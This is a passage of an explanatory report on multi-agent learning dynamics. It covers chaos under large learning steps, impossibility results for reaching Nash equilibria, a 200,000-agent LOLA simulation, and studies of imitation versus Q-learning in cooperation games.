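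Play can become chaotic with two separate learners who have three actions each. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied a pair of reinforcement learners playing Rock-Paper-Scissors, in a version where a tie gives one player a little at the other's expense. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Depending on their starting policies, the learners either followed regular orbits around this equilibrium or played chaotically. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos describe this as Hamiltonian chaos, the kind found in frictionless mechanical systems. A combined measure of the players' distance from equilibrium stays constant, so they neither approach the equilibrium nor drift to the edge of the policy space. Their average policies still converge to the equilibrium.

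Large steps can produce chaos in much simpler games. Suppose that a population of exponential learners plays Hawk-Dove, and that everyone has the same policy and sees the average payoff of each action. With learning rate δ, the odds of playing Hawk are multiplied by e^(−δ(3x − 1)) in each round. For δ up to 3, the population settles at one-third Hawk. With δ = 5, starting from 34 per cent, the share of Hawk runs

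34, 32, 37, 25, 53, 6, 79, 0.4, 36 …

The agents overcorrect each time. When Hawk is slightly too common, they all cut back too far, then all see that Hawk has a high payoff and return to it in even greater numbers.

But the first eight of these shares average 33.3 per cent. Each round lowers the log-odds of Hawk by 5(3x − 1), and after eight rounds the log-odds are almost back to their starting value, so 3x − 1 must have averaged close to zero. The same is true over a long period for any path whose log-odds stay bounded, so the average share approaches one-third.

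In games like Hawk-Dove, where the rarer action tends to pay more, the three models that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared respond differently to larger steps:

| Model | What happens as the step grows |
|---|---|
| Reproduction in separate generations | Always converges to equilibrium |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | Can become unstable if the equilibrium share is between 1/3 and 2/3, and chaotic if it is between about 44 and 56 per cent |
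| Exponential learning | Always becomes unstable, and eventually chaotic unless the equilibrium share is exactly one-half |

Reproduction is stable in their model because a longer generation also increases the growth of the whole population, and dividing by that growth keeps the shares from overshooting. In the imitation model, shares must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the step size. In some games, including this Hawk-Dove game, the step size reaches that limit before the dynamics become unstable. Exponential learning has no such limit on the step size.

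In *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues tested mathematically whether chaos depends on everyone overreacting together, so that a mixed population would smooth it out. Their exponential learners differ in their initial policies and learning rates, and choose between two routes that get slower as more people use them. If all the learning rates are low enough, the population converges to an equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, which has the same mathematical form, a rate below 8/3 for every agent would be enough. The many possible equilibria have the same total traffic on each route but different people using it, and the starting policies determine which one the population reaches.

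If every agent's learning rate is high enough, the population becomes chaotic, except when the two routes are equally good. Differences in learning rate don't prevent this because all the agents respond to the same difference in travel costs. Fast learners shift their log-odds further than slow ones, but in fixed proportion, so the running total of that cost difference determines everyone's policy. Bielawski and colleagues illustrate the result with 999 types of agent whose learning rates range from 6 to 42, on a scale where 8 is the limit for guaranteed convergence.

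Even then, the average traffic on each route converges to its equilibrium value, and so do the average travel costs. A road planner could still use the equilibrium to predict these averages, but not to predict tomorrow's traffic or how often one group of drivers uses a route.

Exploration can restore stability, but the amount needed depends on the game and on how many others each agent plays. Hussain and Belardinelli studied Q-learners on networks with randomly generated payoffs, from zero-sum games to games where the two players' payoffs are unrelated. Learning needed more exploration to settle in games that were further from zero-sum. Earlier work in which everyone played everyone else had found that convergence became rarer as the number of players grew. Hussain and Belardinelli found that convergence depends on how many neighbours each agent has rather than on the total number of agents.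 They derived a formula that is exact only for games with very many actions and networks where all agents have equally many neighbours, though it also agreed with their simulations of smaller games.

### How long the equation remains a good guide

Theorems such as Börgers and Sarin's guarantee that a learner stays close to the solutions of the replicator equation only for a fixed period. How quickly the guarantee runs out depends on how those solutions behave.

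Near a strict equilibrium, paths converge, so the learner may stay close to the equation's solution forever. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, paths neither converge nor separate quickly, and errors build up steadily, so dividing the learning rate by 100 keeps the equation useful for about 100 times as long. In chaotic play, errors grow exponentially. Dividing the learning rate by 100 makes the random errors about ten times smaller, but if small differences double every 10 units of time, the equation stays useful for only about 33 units longer.

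Reducing the noise also takes a lot of experience. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) compared a deterministic learning equation with Q-learners that collected a batch of experience before each update. Over 100 updates, the learners followed the equation more closely as the batch grew from 50 rounds to 5,000, but the larger batch required about 505,000 rounds of play. Letting agents reuse remembered rounds cut this to 5,100. This method worked well for a single agent but not for two agents playing a form of matching pennies, because their memories left out the other player's actions.

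### How dominated actions survive

Under the replicator equation, a dominated action dies out because the ratio of its share to the better action's share falls at a rate at least equal to the payoff gap. But Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2011 that, for any rule that meets four mild conditions, dominated actions survive in some games. The rule must respond continuously to payoffs, move on the whole towards better-paying actions, rest only at Nash equilibria and introduce best replies that are not in use. The theorem doesn't cover imitation, which can't bring back an unused action, or best response, which isn't continuous.

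In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of −2. This version also has a fourth action, Twin, which works like Scissors except that its payoff is always 0.1 lower. Agents compare their own action with each of the others and switch to any better one at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs, regardless of how many agents already use it.

Suppose that 10 per cent of play is Rock, 70 per cent Paper, 15 per cent Scissors and 5 per cent Twin. The payoffs are then:

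| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Net change in share per unit of time | −0.420 | −0.960 | 0.735 | 0.645 |

Twin grows almost as fast as Scissors, because most agents are leaving Paper and both alternatives are much better. Agents move from Twin to Scissors at a rate of only 0.005. Play moves away from the equilibrium in this game, so the population keeps cycling, and Twin gains new users each time Paper becomes common. If play settled down, the slow loss to Scissors would eventually eliminate Twin. By contrast, under the replicator equation, the ratio of Twin to Scissors would shrink by about 10 per cent per unit of time throughout the cycle.

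Whether dominated actions survive can also depend on how a model treats actions whose probability reaches zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm discuss a population model, the projection dynamics, in which actions can repeatedly drop to zero and return, allowing dominated actions to survive. Learners who play the policy closest to their scores in Euclidean distance follow similar equations while the set of actions in use stays the same, but they eliminate dominated actions. A dominated action's running score keeps falling even after its probability reaches zero, so the action cannot return.

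### No rule for every game

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that a better rule still can't lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game if the players' rules are uncoupled, meaning that no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all reinforcement learners are uncoupled. The result holds even for games with only one equilibrium, but it assumes smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on current policies.

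Matching pennies shows why uncoupled rules have trouble converging to a mixed equilibrium. At the game's equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The second player's payoffs can be changed so that, at equilibrium, the first player chooses heads 60 per cent of the time while the second still does so half the time. A rule that converges to equilibrium in every game must keep the first player still at these new policies. Because the first player's rule can't depend on the second player's payoffs, it must also keep the first player still at the same policies in the original game. The same reasoning applies to 55 per cent, 65 per cent and so on. Close to equilibrium, each player's movement therefore depends only on the other player's policy. The same property prevents the replicator equation from attracting separate learners to a mixture.

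In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random can find a pure equilibrium, if one exists, by remembering only the last two rounds. Under one such rule, a player repeats their action if no player changed action between the two rounds and their own action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Once all players have been at an equilibrium for two rounds, they stay there. But they find it by random search, and ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to search.

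With enough players, no simple uncoupled rule without that memory succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) found that simple rules succeed in all but a small share of such games when the number of players is large compared with the number of actions.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the restriction on what players know. They found a two-player game with three actions each in which no continuous, deterministic rule without memory can achieve a strong form of convergence, even if the rule uses everybody's payoffs. This form requires that arbitrarily small errors can't carry play away from the equilibria and back again.

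The equilibria of that game form a closed loop with six sides. A continuous rule can't move the whole space of possible policies onto this loop, because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. Convergence can also fail for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it can fail for amounts up to about 0.09, and this happens across a range of games, not only in isolated cases.

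The theorem about exact equilibria depends on an unusual game. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that convergent rules exist for almost all two-player games. The simplest rule is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. This is not a useful model of learning, because the players would need to know the equilibrium before they started, and no known method computes one efficiently in every game.

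Biggar and colleagues therefore suspect that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if players could always compute their next step efficiently under some convergent rule, Nash equilibria could also be computed efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. They proved this for the rule of moving straight to an equilibrium, but not for convergent rules in general. The general case is harder because a rule whose steps are easy to compute could still take exponentially many of them to reach an equilibrium.

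## Simulated societies of gradient learners and opponent-aware learners

Most theorems about learning in populations assume that agents respond to current payoffs as if the other agents will not change. Large populations of learners that expect others to change, and try to influence how, are hard to analyse, so researchers simulate them. *Evolution with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulates such learners in populations of 200,000 agents. The paper is the first version of the study from which this report has taken its Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and Rock-Paper-Scissors matrices so far.

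### The simulation

The same 200,000 agents persist for the whole run, with no births, deaths or copying. Each agent has a softmax policy with one logit per action, and the starting policies vary around the uniform policy, which chooses every action equally often. At each step, the program pairs the agents at random. Each pair plays one game, and then both agents make one learning step.

Each agent calculates its expected payoff against its partner's whole policy and follows the exact gradient, instead of sampling an action and waiting for a payoff. For ordinary learners, this is softmax policy gradient, which barely changes a policy that is already nearly pure.

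Opponent-aware learning is normally slow to compute because it requires differentiating a neural network twice. In Bouteiller and colleagues' simulations, a policy is only two or three numbers, and the expected payoff is a product of two policies and the payoff matrix, so they worked out the derivatives by hand. Each learning step then takes a few multiplications of tiny matrices. No agent belongs to two pairs at once, so a graphics card can update all 100,000 pairs together. Every experiment ran on one ordinary computer.

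### What LOLA adds to policy gradient

The opponent-aware rule is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, devised for agents who play each other repeatedly. ("Opponent" here means any other player, including one with shared interests.)

Let v₁ and v₂ be the two agents' expected payoffs and θ₁ and θ₂ their logits, and write ∇₁ for the slope with respect to θ₁. An ordinary learner climbs v₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner climbs

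v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂v₂

This is what the agent would earn after its partner had taken one ordinary gradient step with learning rate η. If that step is small, the expression is close to v₁ + Δθ₂·∇₂v₁. Both Δθ₂ and ∇₂v₁ depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives a slope with three terms:

∇₁v₁ + η(∇₁∇₂v₁)ᵀ∇₂v₂ + η(∇₁∇₂v₂)ᵀ∇₂v₁

The three terms are, in order, the ordinary gradient, a look-ahead term and a shaping term. The look-ahead term adjusts the agent's update for the partner's next step, treating that step as fixed. The shaping term accounts for the agent's influence on that step and moves the agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn something that benefits the agent.

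Suppose that two agents each hunt stag half the time, that a stag is worth 1.8, and that η = 1. The terms then push the first agent's logit for Stag as follows:

| Term | What it responds to | Push towards Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The partner's current policy | −0.025 |
| Look-ahead | The step the partner is about to take | −0.006 |
| Shaping | The agent's influence on that step | +0.051 |
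| Total | | +0.020 |

Stag earns 0.9 against this partner and Hare earns 1, so the gradient points to Hare. The partner is about to move towards Hare for the same reason, which will make Stag even less rewarding. But the more the agent hunts stag, the more its partner gains from learning to do the same, and the benefit to a stag hunter of having such a partner outweighs the other two effects.

Foerster and colleagues left out the look-ahead term, which Bouteiller and colleagues included. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that keep the look-ahead term and drop the shaping term. It proves that these agents converge to stable equilibria when they start nearby, which LOLA doesn't guarantee. But they mostly defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

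### Shaping a partner who leaves

In that repeated game, each agent can base its next action on the previous round. Foerster and colleagues found that two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last action. Playing tit-for-tat gives the partner a reason to cooperate, and the agent benefits when the partner does. Foerster and colleagues also found that switching from ordinary learning to LOLA benefited each agent individually.

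In the population of 200,000, partners separate after one game, and the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is 1 in 199,999. Bouteiller and colleagues justify the use of LOLA by treating each partner as a sample of the population and of the direction in which it is changing. This is a good reason for the look-ahead term, because the step this partner is about to take is a fair forecast of what the next partner will be like, but not for the shaping term, because a different agent will almost certainly be the next to play the partner that was shaped.

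Letcher and colleagues raised a similar objection for fixed pairs, that a partner can't react to an agent's new policy until the next step. With random pairing, the agent has a new partner by that step.

Shaping therefore works like a contribution to a public good. If everyone does it, everyone meets partners who have learned to hunt stag. But an ordinary learner in the same population would meet the same partners without giving up payoff to teach anyone. The LOLA learners in the simulation keep shaping only because no agent can change its learning rule.

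### Predicting a population from one learner

Bouteiller and colleagues expected each population to behave somewhat like a single agent that learns by playing against itself, starting from the population's average policy. Their reasoning was the population-policy equivalence, applied to members that randomise. They ran both versions:

| Game and rule | One agent against itself | 200,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
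| Stag Hunt, policy gradient | Hare from most starting points | Everyone hunts hare |
| Stag Hunt, LOLA | Stag from most starting points | Everyone hunts stag |
| Hawk-Dove, policy gradient | The mixed equilibrium | Separate Hawks and Doves, with the average at the mixed equilibrium |
| Hawk-Dove, LOLA | About 70 per cent Hawk | The same as for policy gradient |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, policy gradient | Spirals slowly outwards | Three camps that grow and shrink in turn |
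| Rock-Paper-Scissors, LOLA | Spirals in to even mixing | Everyone mixes evenly |

The single agent predicted the outcome of the Stag Hunt under both rules, but it did not predict the specialists in Hawk-Dove or the camps in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

### Stag Hunt

With a stag worth 1.8, Stag has a higher payoff than Hare only when it makes up more than 56 per cent of play. The agents start at about 50 per cent, so ordinary learners drift to Hare. For a LOLA learner that plays against itself with η = 1, the tipping point from the formula is about 47 per cent.

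The two populations reach opposite equilibria because they start between these two tipping points. If both had started at 30 per cent, or both at 70, the two rules would probably have led to the same equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues confirmed in further runs that the value of the stag also matters. With η = 1, an agent that starts at one-half and plays against itself learns Stag only if a stag is worth more than about 1.7.

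LOLA learners can lead ordinary learners to hunt stag, but only if there are enough of them. With a stag worth 1.8, they had to make up more than 86 per cent of the population before everyone hunted stag. This threshold falls as the stag becomes more valuable and reaches zero at 2. At that value, Stag and Hare have equal payoffs when Stag is played half the time, so ordinary learners no longer start with a reason to prefer Hare.

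### Hawk-Dove

A LOLA learner that plays Hawk-Dove against itself settles at about 70 per cent Hawk, and the formula gives the same figure for η = 1. Its average payoff there is −0.47, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium of one-third Hawk. The shaping term causes this because the more Hawk an agent plays, the more its partner gains by learning Dove, and an agent earns more against a Dove. Both agents therefore play more Hawk to push each other toward Dove, but neither backs down.

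Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with a tandem whose riders face in opposite directions. The bicycle moves properly only if one rider pedals backwards, but both would rather pedal forwards. Each LOLA learner pedals forwards, predicting that the other will adjust. If they converge, both end up worse off than at equilibrium, whatever their learning rate.

In the large population, most agents come close to always playing Hawk or always playing Dove under both rules. The average goes to the mixed equilibrium, so LOLA learners don't end up at 70 per cent. In the LOLA formula, both the look-ahead and the shaping term contain the factor y²(1 − y)², where y is the partner's probability of playing Hawk. This factor is more than 600 times smaller for a partner that plays Hawk 99 per cent of the time than for one that is equally likely to play Hawk or Dove. The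 formula therefore suggests that LOLA turns into ordinary policy gradient because a partner that has specialised barely learns, which leaves little to anticipate or shape.

The extra terms still matter early on, while most agents are undecided. Bouteiller and colleagues observed that LOLA learners specialised faster at first but the population took longer to settle. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, half of the Hawks and half of the Doves were LOLA learners. Bouteiller and colleagues had guessed from the 70 per cent figure that the LOLA learners would become the Hawks.

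Agents probably specialise because their partners vary, even though Hawk and Dove have the same expected payoff at the mixed equilibrium. Meeting a Hawk pushes an agent towards Dove, and meeting a Dove pushes it half as hard towards Hawk. There are twice as many Doves, so the pushes cancel on average, but each agent's strategy still shifts with the partners it happens to meet. These shifts are large while the agent mixes the two actions and tiny once it plays almost only one, so agents accumulate near pure Hawk and pure Dove. After 10,000 steps, it was still unclear whether every agent would specialise.

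On this account, specialising doesn't benefit the agents, and it happens only if their policies differ at the start. If every agent started by playing Hawk with probability exactly one-third, none would ever change, because agents that see each other's exact policies don't experience lucky or unlucky rounds.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Ordinary gradient learners also specialise when they play Rock-Paper-Scissors. They split into three groups of roughly equal size, one for each action, and the members of each group nearly always play its action. After about 4,000 steps, chance makes one group slightly larger than the others. A few agents then switch to the action that beats it, the group playing that action becomes the largest, and the population starts to cycle.

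Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the camps to softmax, and the effect is large enough to support their explanation. Suppose that 40 per cent of play is Rock and the rest is split evenly between Paper and Scissors, so Paper has the highest payoff. An agent that plays Rock 98 per cent of the time and the other actions 1 per cent each moves towards Paper about 1,100 times more slowly than an agent that plays each action a third of the time, so specialists are stuck even though they would do better by switching.

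The camps may therefore reflect softmax policy gradient more than learning in general. Neural Replicator Dynamics, the one-line change to policy gradient proposed by Hennes and colleagues, would move the same Rock specialist towards Paper a hundred times faster. Agents using it might still become different from one another as they met different partners, but a camp of them could hardly keep playing the same action for thousands of steps while a better one was available. Rerunning the simulation with that rule would test this.

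LOLA learners quickly converge on playing each action a third of the time. In a zero-sum game, whatever helps the partner hurts the agent, and the look-ahead and shaping terms are equal. An agent that plays too much Rock anticipates that its partner will learn Paper, so it plays Rock less. This correction depends on the agent's own policy, which is necessary for separate learners to settle on a mixture.

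Bouteiller and colleagues report that the whole population came to mix equally among the three actions even when 70 per cent of its members were ordinary learners. This is harder to explain, because once the population average is one-third for each action, an ordinary learner has no reason to return to an equal mix itself.

They conclude that ordinary learning sustains diversity in this game and that LOLA reduces it, and they relate the camps to an ecological theory of how competing species coexist. The conclusion holds for differences between individuals, but the overall mix of actions is about as diverse in both populations. Three equal camps play each action about a third of the time, and so does a population of individuals who each mix the three actions evenly.

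### Random and fixed partners

In all of these games, the population's average policy ended up near a Nash equilibrium, even where a single learner playing against itself did not. Bouteiller and colleagues warn that this is a consequence of random matching. Their counterexample is a Hawk-Dove population in which the same two agents always play each other. In each pair, one agent learns to play Hawk and the other learns to play Dove, so half of all play is Hawk instead of a third. The average payoff rises from 2/3 under random matching to 1, but the Hawks get 2 and the Doves get nothing.

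Random matching has this effect because all the agents face the same opponents on average. As long as one action has a higher expected payoff than the other, it does so for everyone, and ordinary learners all tend to move towards it until the payoffs are equal. In fixed pairs, each agent's payoffs depend on its one partner, and nothing drives the population average to any particular value. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two ordinary learners who both start at 70 per cent Stag would learn to hunt stag if they stayed together. If they were instead matched at random in a population that averages 50 per cent Stag, they would learn to hunt hare.

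Most real interactions fall between these extremes, because people can leave a bad partner and keep a good one. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed this kind of partner choice for ordinary policy-gradient learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains b if the partner cooperates and gives up c by cooperating. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it updates after playing several rounds.

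If partners always stay together, or always separate, the average dynamics lead everyone to defect. Staying together doesn't help because an agent with only one probability can't respond to what its partner did. Cooperation can grow if a pair stays together only when both cooperated. With two rounds per episode, it does so when

bV > 2c

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. If b = 10 and c = 1, the variance has to exceed 0.2. A population in which half the agents cooperate 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent just qualifies.

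The condition involves variance because cooperating helps an agent keep a partner who has just cooperated. Such a partner is better than a random replacement only if some agents cooperate more than others. The opposite rule, under which a pair stays together only when both defected, gives the same condition because it keeps defectors paired with each other. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. But cooperation doesn't become universal in the average dynamics, and in two-round episodes it stops growing once the variance falls to 2c/b.

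### One-shot games and exact gradients

Bouteiller and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only one-shot games, so a LOLA agent cannot reward or punish a partner for its last action. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shaping term even favours defection. A partner gains 1 by defecting against a defector and 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so an agent that cooperates more teaches its partner to defect faster. LOLA's success in the Stag Hunt is therefore no evidence that opponent-aware populations would cooperate in other one-shot dilemmas.

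Computing exact gradients also requires the agents to know a lot. An ordinary learner has to know the payoff matrix and its partner's probabilities, and a LOLA learner also needs the partner's learning rate. LOLA learners also assume that the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is never true in a population made up entirely of LOLA learners. Foerster and colleagues developed versions that estimate the gradients and the partner's policy from play. These versions gave similar but noisier results for two agents who keep playing each other. An agent that meets each partner only once would have to estimate the partner's policy from a single action.

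### Opponent-aware learning since the simulation

Later work has removed some of these assumptions, but mostly in small groups with repeated play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, object to giving an agent a fixed theory of how its partner learns. Their agents are sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, and they play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds with one partner at a time. Half of the partners are other learners and the rest follow random fixed strategies. The agent isn't told which kind it is playing.

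These agents learned to cooperate with each other without a LOLA term. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents defected. The researchers argue that an agent trained on varied partners learns to adapt to each one during the game, and that a partner can exploit this to make the agent cooperate on unfair terms. When two such agents try to exploit each other, both end up cooperating more. This adaptation happens within a long game against one partner, so the mechanism wouldn't work if partners changed every round.

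Shaping can also be purely exploitative. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language-model agents in repeated games, with one shaper against one learning opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper had to incentivize cooperation for longer before it could exploit opponents that initially tended to defect.

The Advantage Alignment method comes closer to what a large population would need. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it as able to handle more than two agents and incomplete information. An agent using it does not differentiate through other agents' learning steps. If the agent has done better than expected so far in an episode, it gives extra weight to actions that benefit the others, and if it has done worse, to actions that harm them. In a one-round episode there is no earlier play to respond to, so the extra weight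 is zero and the agent learns like any other gradient learner.

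## Evidence on imitation and reinforcement from models and experiments

Two populations that play the same game can reach opposite equilibria because their members learn by different rules, as ordinary learners and LOLA learners did in the Stag Hunt. A model of human behaviour therefore needs to use the same learning rule that people do. Most models of human cooperation have assumed that people copy neighbours who earn more. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning often describes people better, partly because people can usually see what others do but not what they earn.

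Simulations confirm that cooperation can depend on the revision protocol. But most also change what the agents remember and how far ahead they look, and either change can affect cooperation on its own. In experiments with people, copying and learning from payoffs are hard to distinguish because they often lead to the same choices.

### Copying and Q-learning in a public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed multiplier, and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours. With five players and a multiplier of 4, a contribution of 1 becomes 4, and each player receives 0.8. The contributor loses 0.2,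 while the group gains 3. A player earns more by not contributing whenever the multiplier is below 5.

When agents revised by copying, cooperation survived only if the multiplier was above about 4.59. They used the Fermi rule, under which an agent is more likely to copy a neighbour the more the neighbour's payoff exceeds its own. When the agents were Q-learners, a multiplier of about 3.29 was enough. At these thresholds, contributing lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.08 under copying and 0.34 under Q-learning, so the Q-learners kept cooperating when the loss was about four times as large. Cooperators that revised by copying survived in clusters, where they mostly met each other, while cooperating Q-learners were scattered across the grid.

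The Q-learners had two advantages that the copiers lacked, besides their protocol. They could see whether contributors were a majority, half or a minority of their neighbours, and they kept separate Q-values for each case. They also valued future rounds, each counting 90 per cent as much as the one before.

If the multiplier is 3.3 and one of an agent's neighbours contributes, the agent gets 0.32 by contributing and 0.66 by withholding, so contributing lowers its immediate payoff. Zheng and colleagues explain that withholding tends to return the neighbourhood to a state where nobody contributes and everybody gets nothing, whereas contributing can lead to a better one. An agent must look ahead to take this into account. Cooperation failed to emerge when they made the agents short-sighted, or made them forget quickly by raising the learning rate. Reinforcement alone therefore doesn't explain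 the lower threshold.

Letting Q-learners opt out of the game for a fixed income of 1 lowered the threshold to about 2.02. This option changes the game rather than the protocol, so the figure isn't comparable with the 4.59 for copiers who had to play. In earlier models where copiers could opt out, cooperators, defectors and non-participants replaced one another in waves. The Q-learners produced no such waves, but they cooperated less when the multiplier was raised from 2.13 to 2.50.

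In simpler games, the protocol often makes little difference. Zhang (2019) simulated Q-learners in two-player games with two actions and in most cases found about as much cooperation as in traditional evolutionary models. The exception was the snowdrift game, whose payoffs have the same order as those in Hawk-Dove. In that game, cooperation among Q-learners rose and fell periodically.

### Q-learners that remember the last round

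Memory and foresight are easier to study with only two agents. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), two Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma for millions of rounds. Each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1.2 and the cooperator lost 0.2. Each agent kept separate Q-values for the four combinations of actions the pair could have played in the previous round. It chose the action with the higher Q-value 99 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise.

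Agents with a low learning rate and a strong concern for the future cooperated most of the time. They behaved much like "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that repeats an action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. If one agent defects by chance, it gets 1.2 and defects again, while its partner loses 0.2 and switches to defection. Both then get 0, so they switch back to cooperation.

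A single defection therefore gains 0.2 now and loses 1 in the next round. It isn't worthwhile if the agent values the next round at more than a fifth of the current one. This calculation applies equally whether the agent learns by reinforcement or works it out in advance. An agent with no memory of the last round couldn't follow the strategy.

Cooperation depends on learning rate as well as foresight. Ding and colleagues found that short-sighted agents still cooperated, though less, if their learning rate was low, while defection took over among agents that were both short-sighted and forgetful. A low learning rate probably helps because each agent's partner is also learning, and an agent that overwrites its experience after every surprise gives its partner no stable behavior to learn from.

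### Learned reciprocity in a population

The October 2026 study of reactive strategies moves from pairs to a population of 2,500 agents. Each agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. All pairs play an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b. Every agent then takes a gradient step towards a higher average payoff against the whole population.

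Whether an agent benefits from cooperating more depends on how strongly its partner reciprocates. Let x be the agent's long-run rate of cooperation, y its partner's, and p and q the partner's two probabilities. The partner cooperates at the rate

y = q + (p − q)x

and the agent's average payoff is by − cx. If the agent raises x slightly, its payoff changes by b(p − q) − c for each unit of increase. Cooperating more therefore pays when p − q is greater than c/b. In the main simulations, c is half of b, so the partner has to be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

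*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* reports that the outcome depends on whether the agents learn at the same speed. If all of them have a learning rate of 0.2, the population ends up always defecting. If their rates vary between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, in which agents cooperate almost always after their opponent cooperates and about half the time after their opponent defects.

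Populations with mixed learning speeds and those with a single speed both start with randomly chosen strategies. Few agents reciprocate strongly, so agents don't gain by cooperating and everyone becomes less forgiving. In the mixed population, fast learners also lose most of their willingness to return cooperation. Some slow learners are still willing to return it when forgiveness has disappeared, and the rest of the population can then gain by cooperating with them. When all agents learn at the same speed, too few strong reciprocators remain for others to gain this way.

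In earlier models where agents copied successful strategies and occasionally mutated, populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Agents that learn at different rates settle on cooperation. If they all learn at the same rate, they end in permanent defection and do worse than agents that copy, although random noise in the learning steps can also lead them to cooperate. Variation in learning rates can therefore matter as much as whether agents copy or learn.

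These agents base their actions on past play but don't anticipate how others will learn. Their payoff is an average over an endless game, so future rounds count as much as the current one. They also know the exact slope of that payoff, which a person playing a few dozen rounds would have to estimate from experience.

### What Q-learners observe

Modellers must choose what information a Q-learner uses to tell situations apart. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learners on a grid with between one and twelve neighbours each and let them see how many of those neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was highest with about three neighbours. Agents with one neighbour almost always defected, except when they explored. Agents with twelve had 26 Q-values to learn and never settled on a policy. They changed their action in about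 14 per cent of rounds, far more often than exploration alone would explain, and when they cooperated, they usually went back to defecting after one round.

Ku and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information is best. However, agents with more neighbours also play with more partners, and a single agent's cooperation has less effect on what a larger group does. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of group size. Giving every agent twelve partners but showing it the actions of only three would separate them.

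The result was similar on networks where a few agents, called hubs, have many links. Agents with four links cooperated most, and hubs hardly cooperated. In models of copying, by contrast, hubs usually cooperate and help cooperation spread, because their many games give them high total payoffs, which leads their neighbours to copy them.

### How often people copy

Zheng and colleagues report in their review that imitation explains about 62 per cent of people's strategy choices. The figure comes from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), in which Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tested 400 biology students in groups of sixteen. Each student had four neighbours on a small grid and chose one action to play against all of them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the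 cooperator nothing. In fifteen groups, the students kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds. In the other ten, the computer rearranged the students after every round.

Traulsen and colleagues examined the 5,760 decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours. They counted how often a student's next action was the one that had earned most in the neighbourhood, including the student's own. The 62 per cent is where the count started, and it rose during the experiment. It also includes lucky matches, because a student who chooses at random between two actions matches the most successful one half the time. If 38 per cent of choices fail to match and all of these are random, about another 38 per cent should be random choices that happen to match. That leaves 24 per cent as real copying. The curve that they fitted to their data gives these values:

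| Decision | Matches the most successful action | Copying, after removing lucky matches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 24% |
| Tenth | 73% | 46% |
| Twenty-fourth | 84% | 69% |

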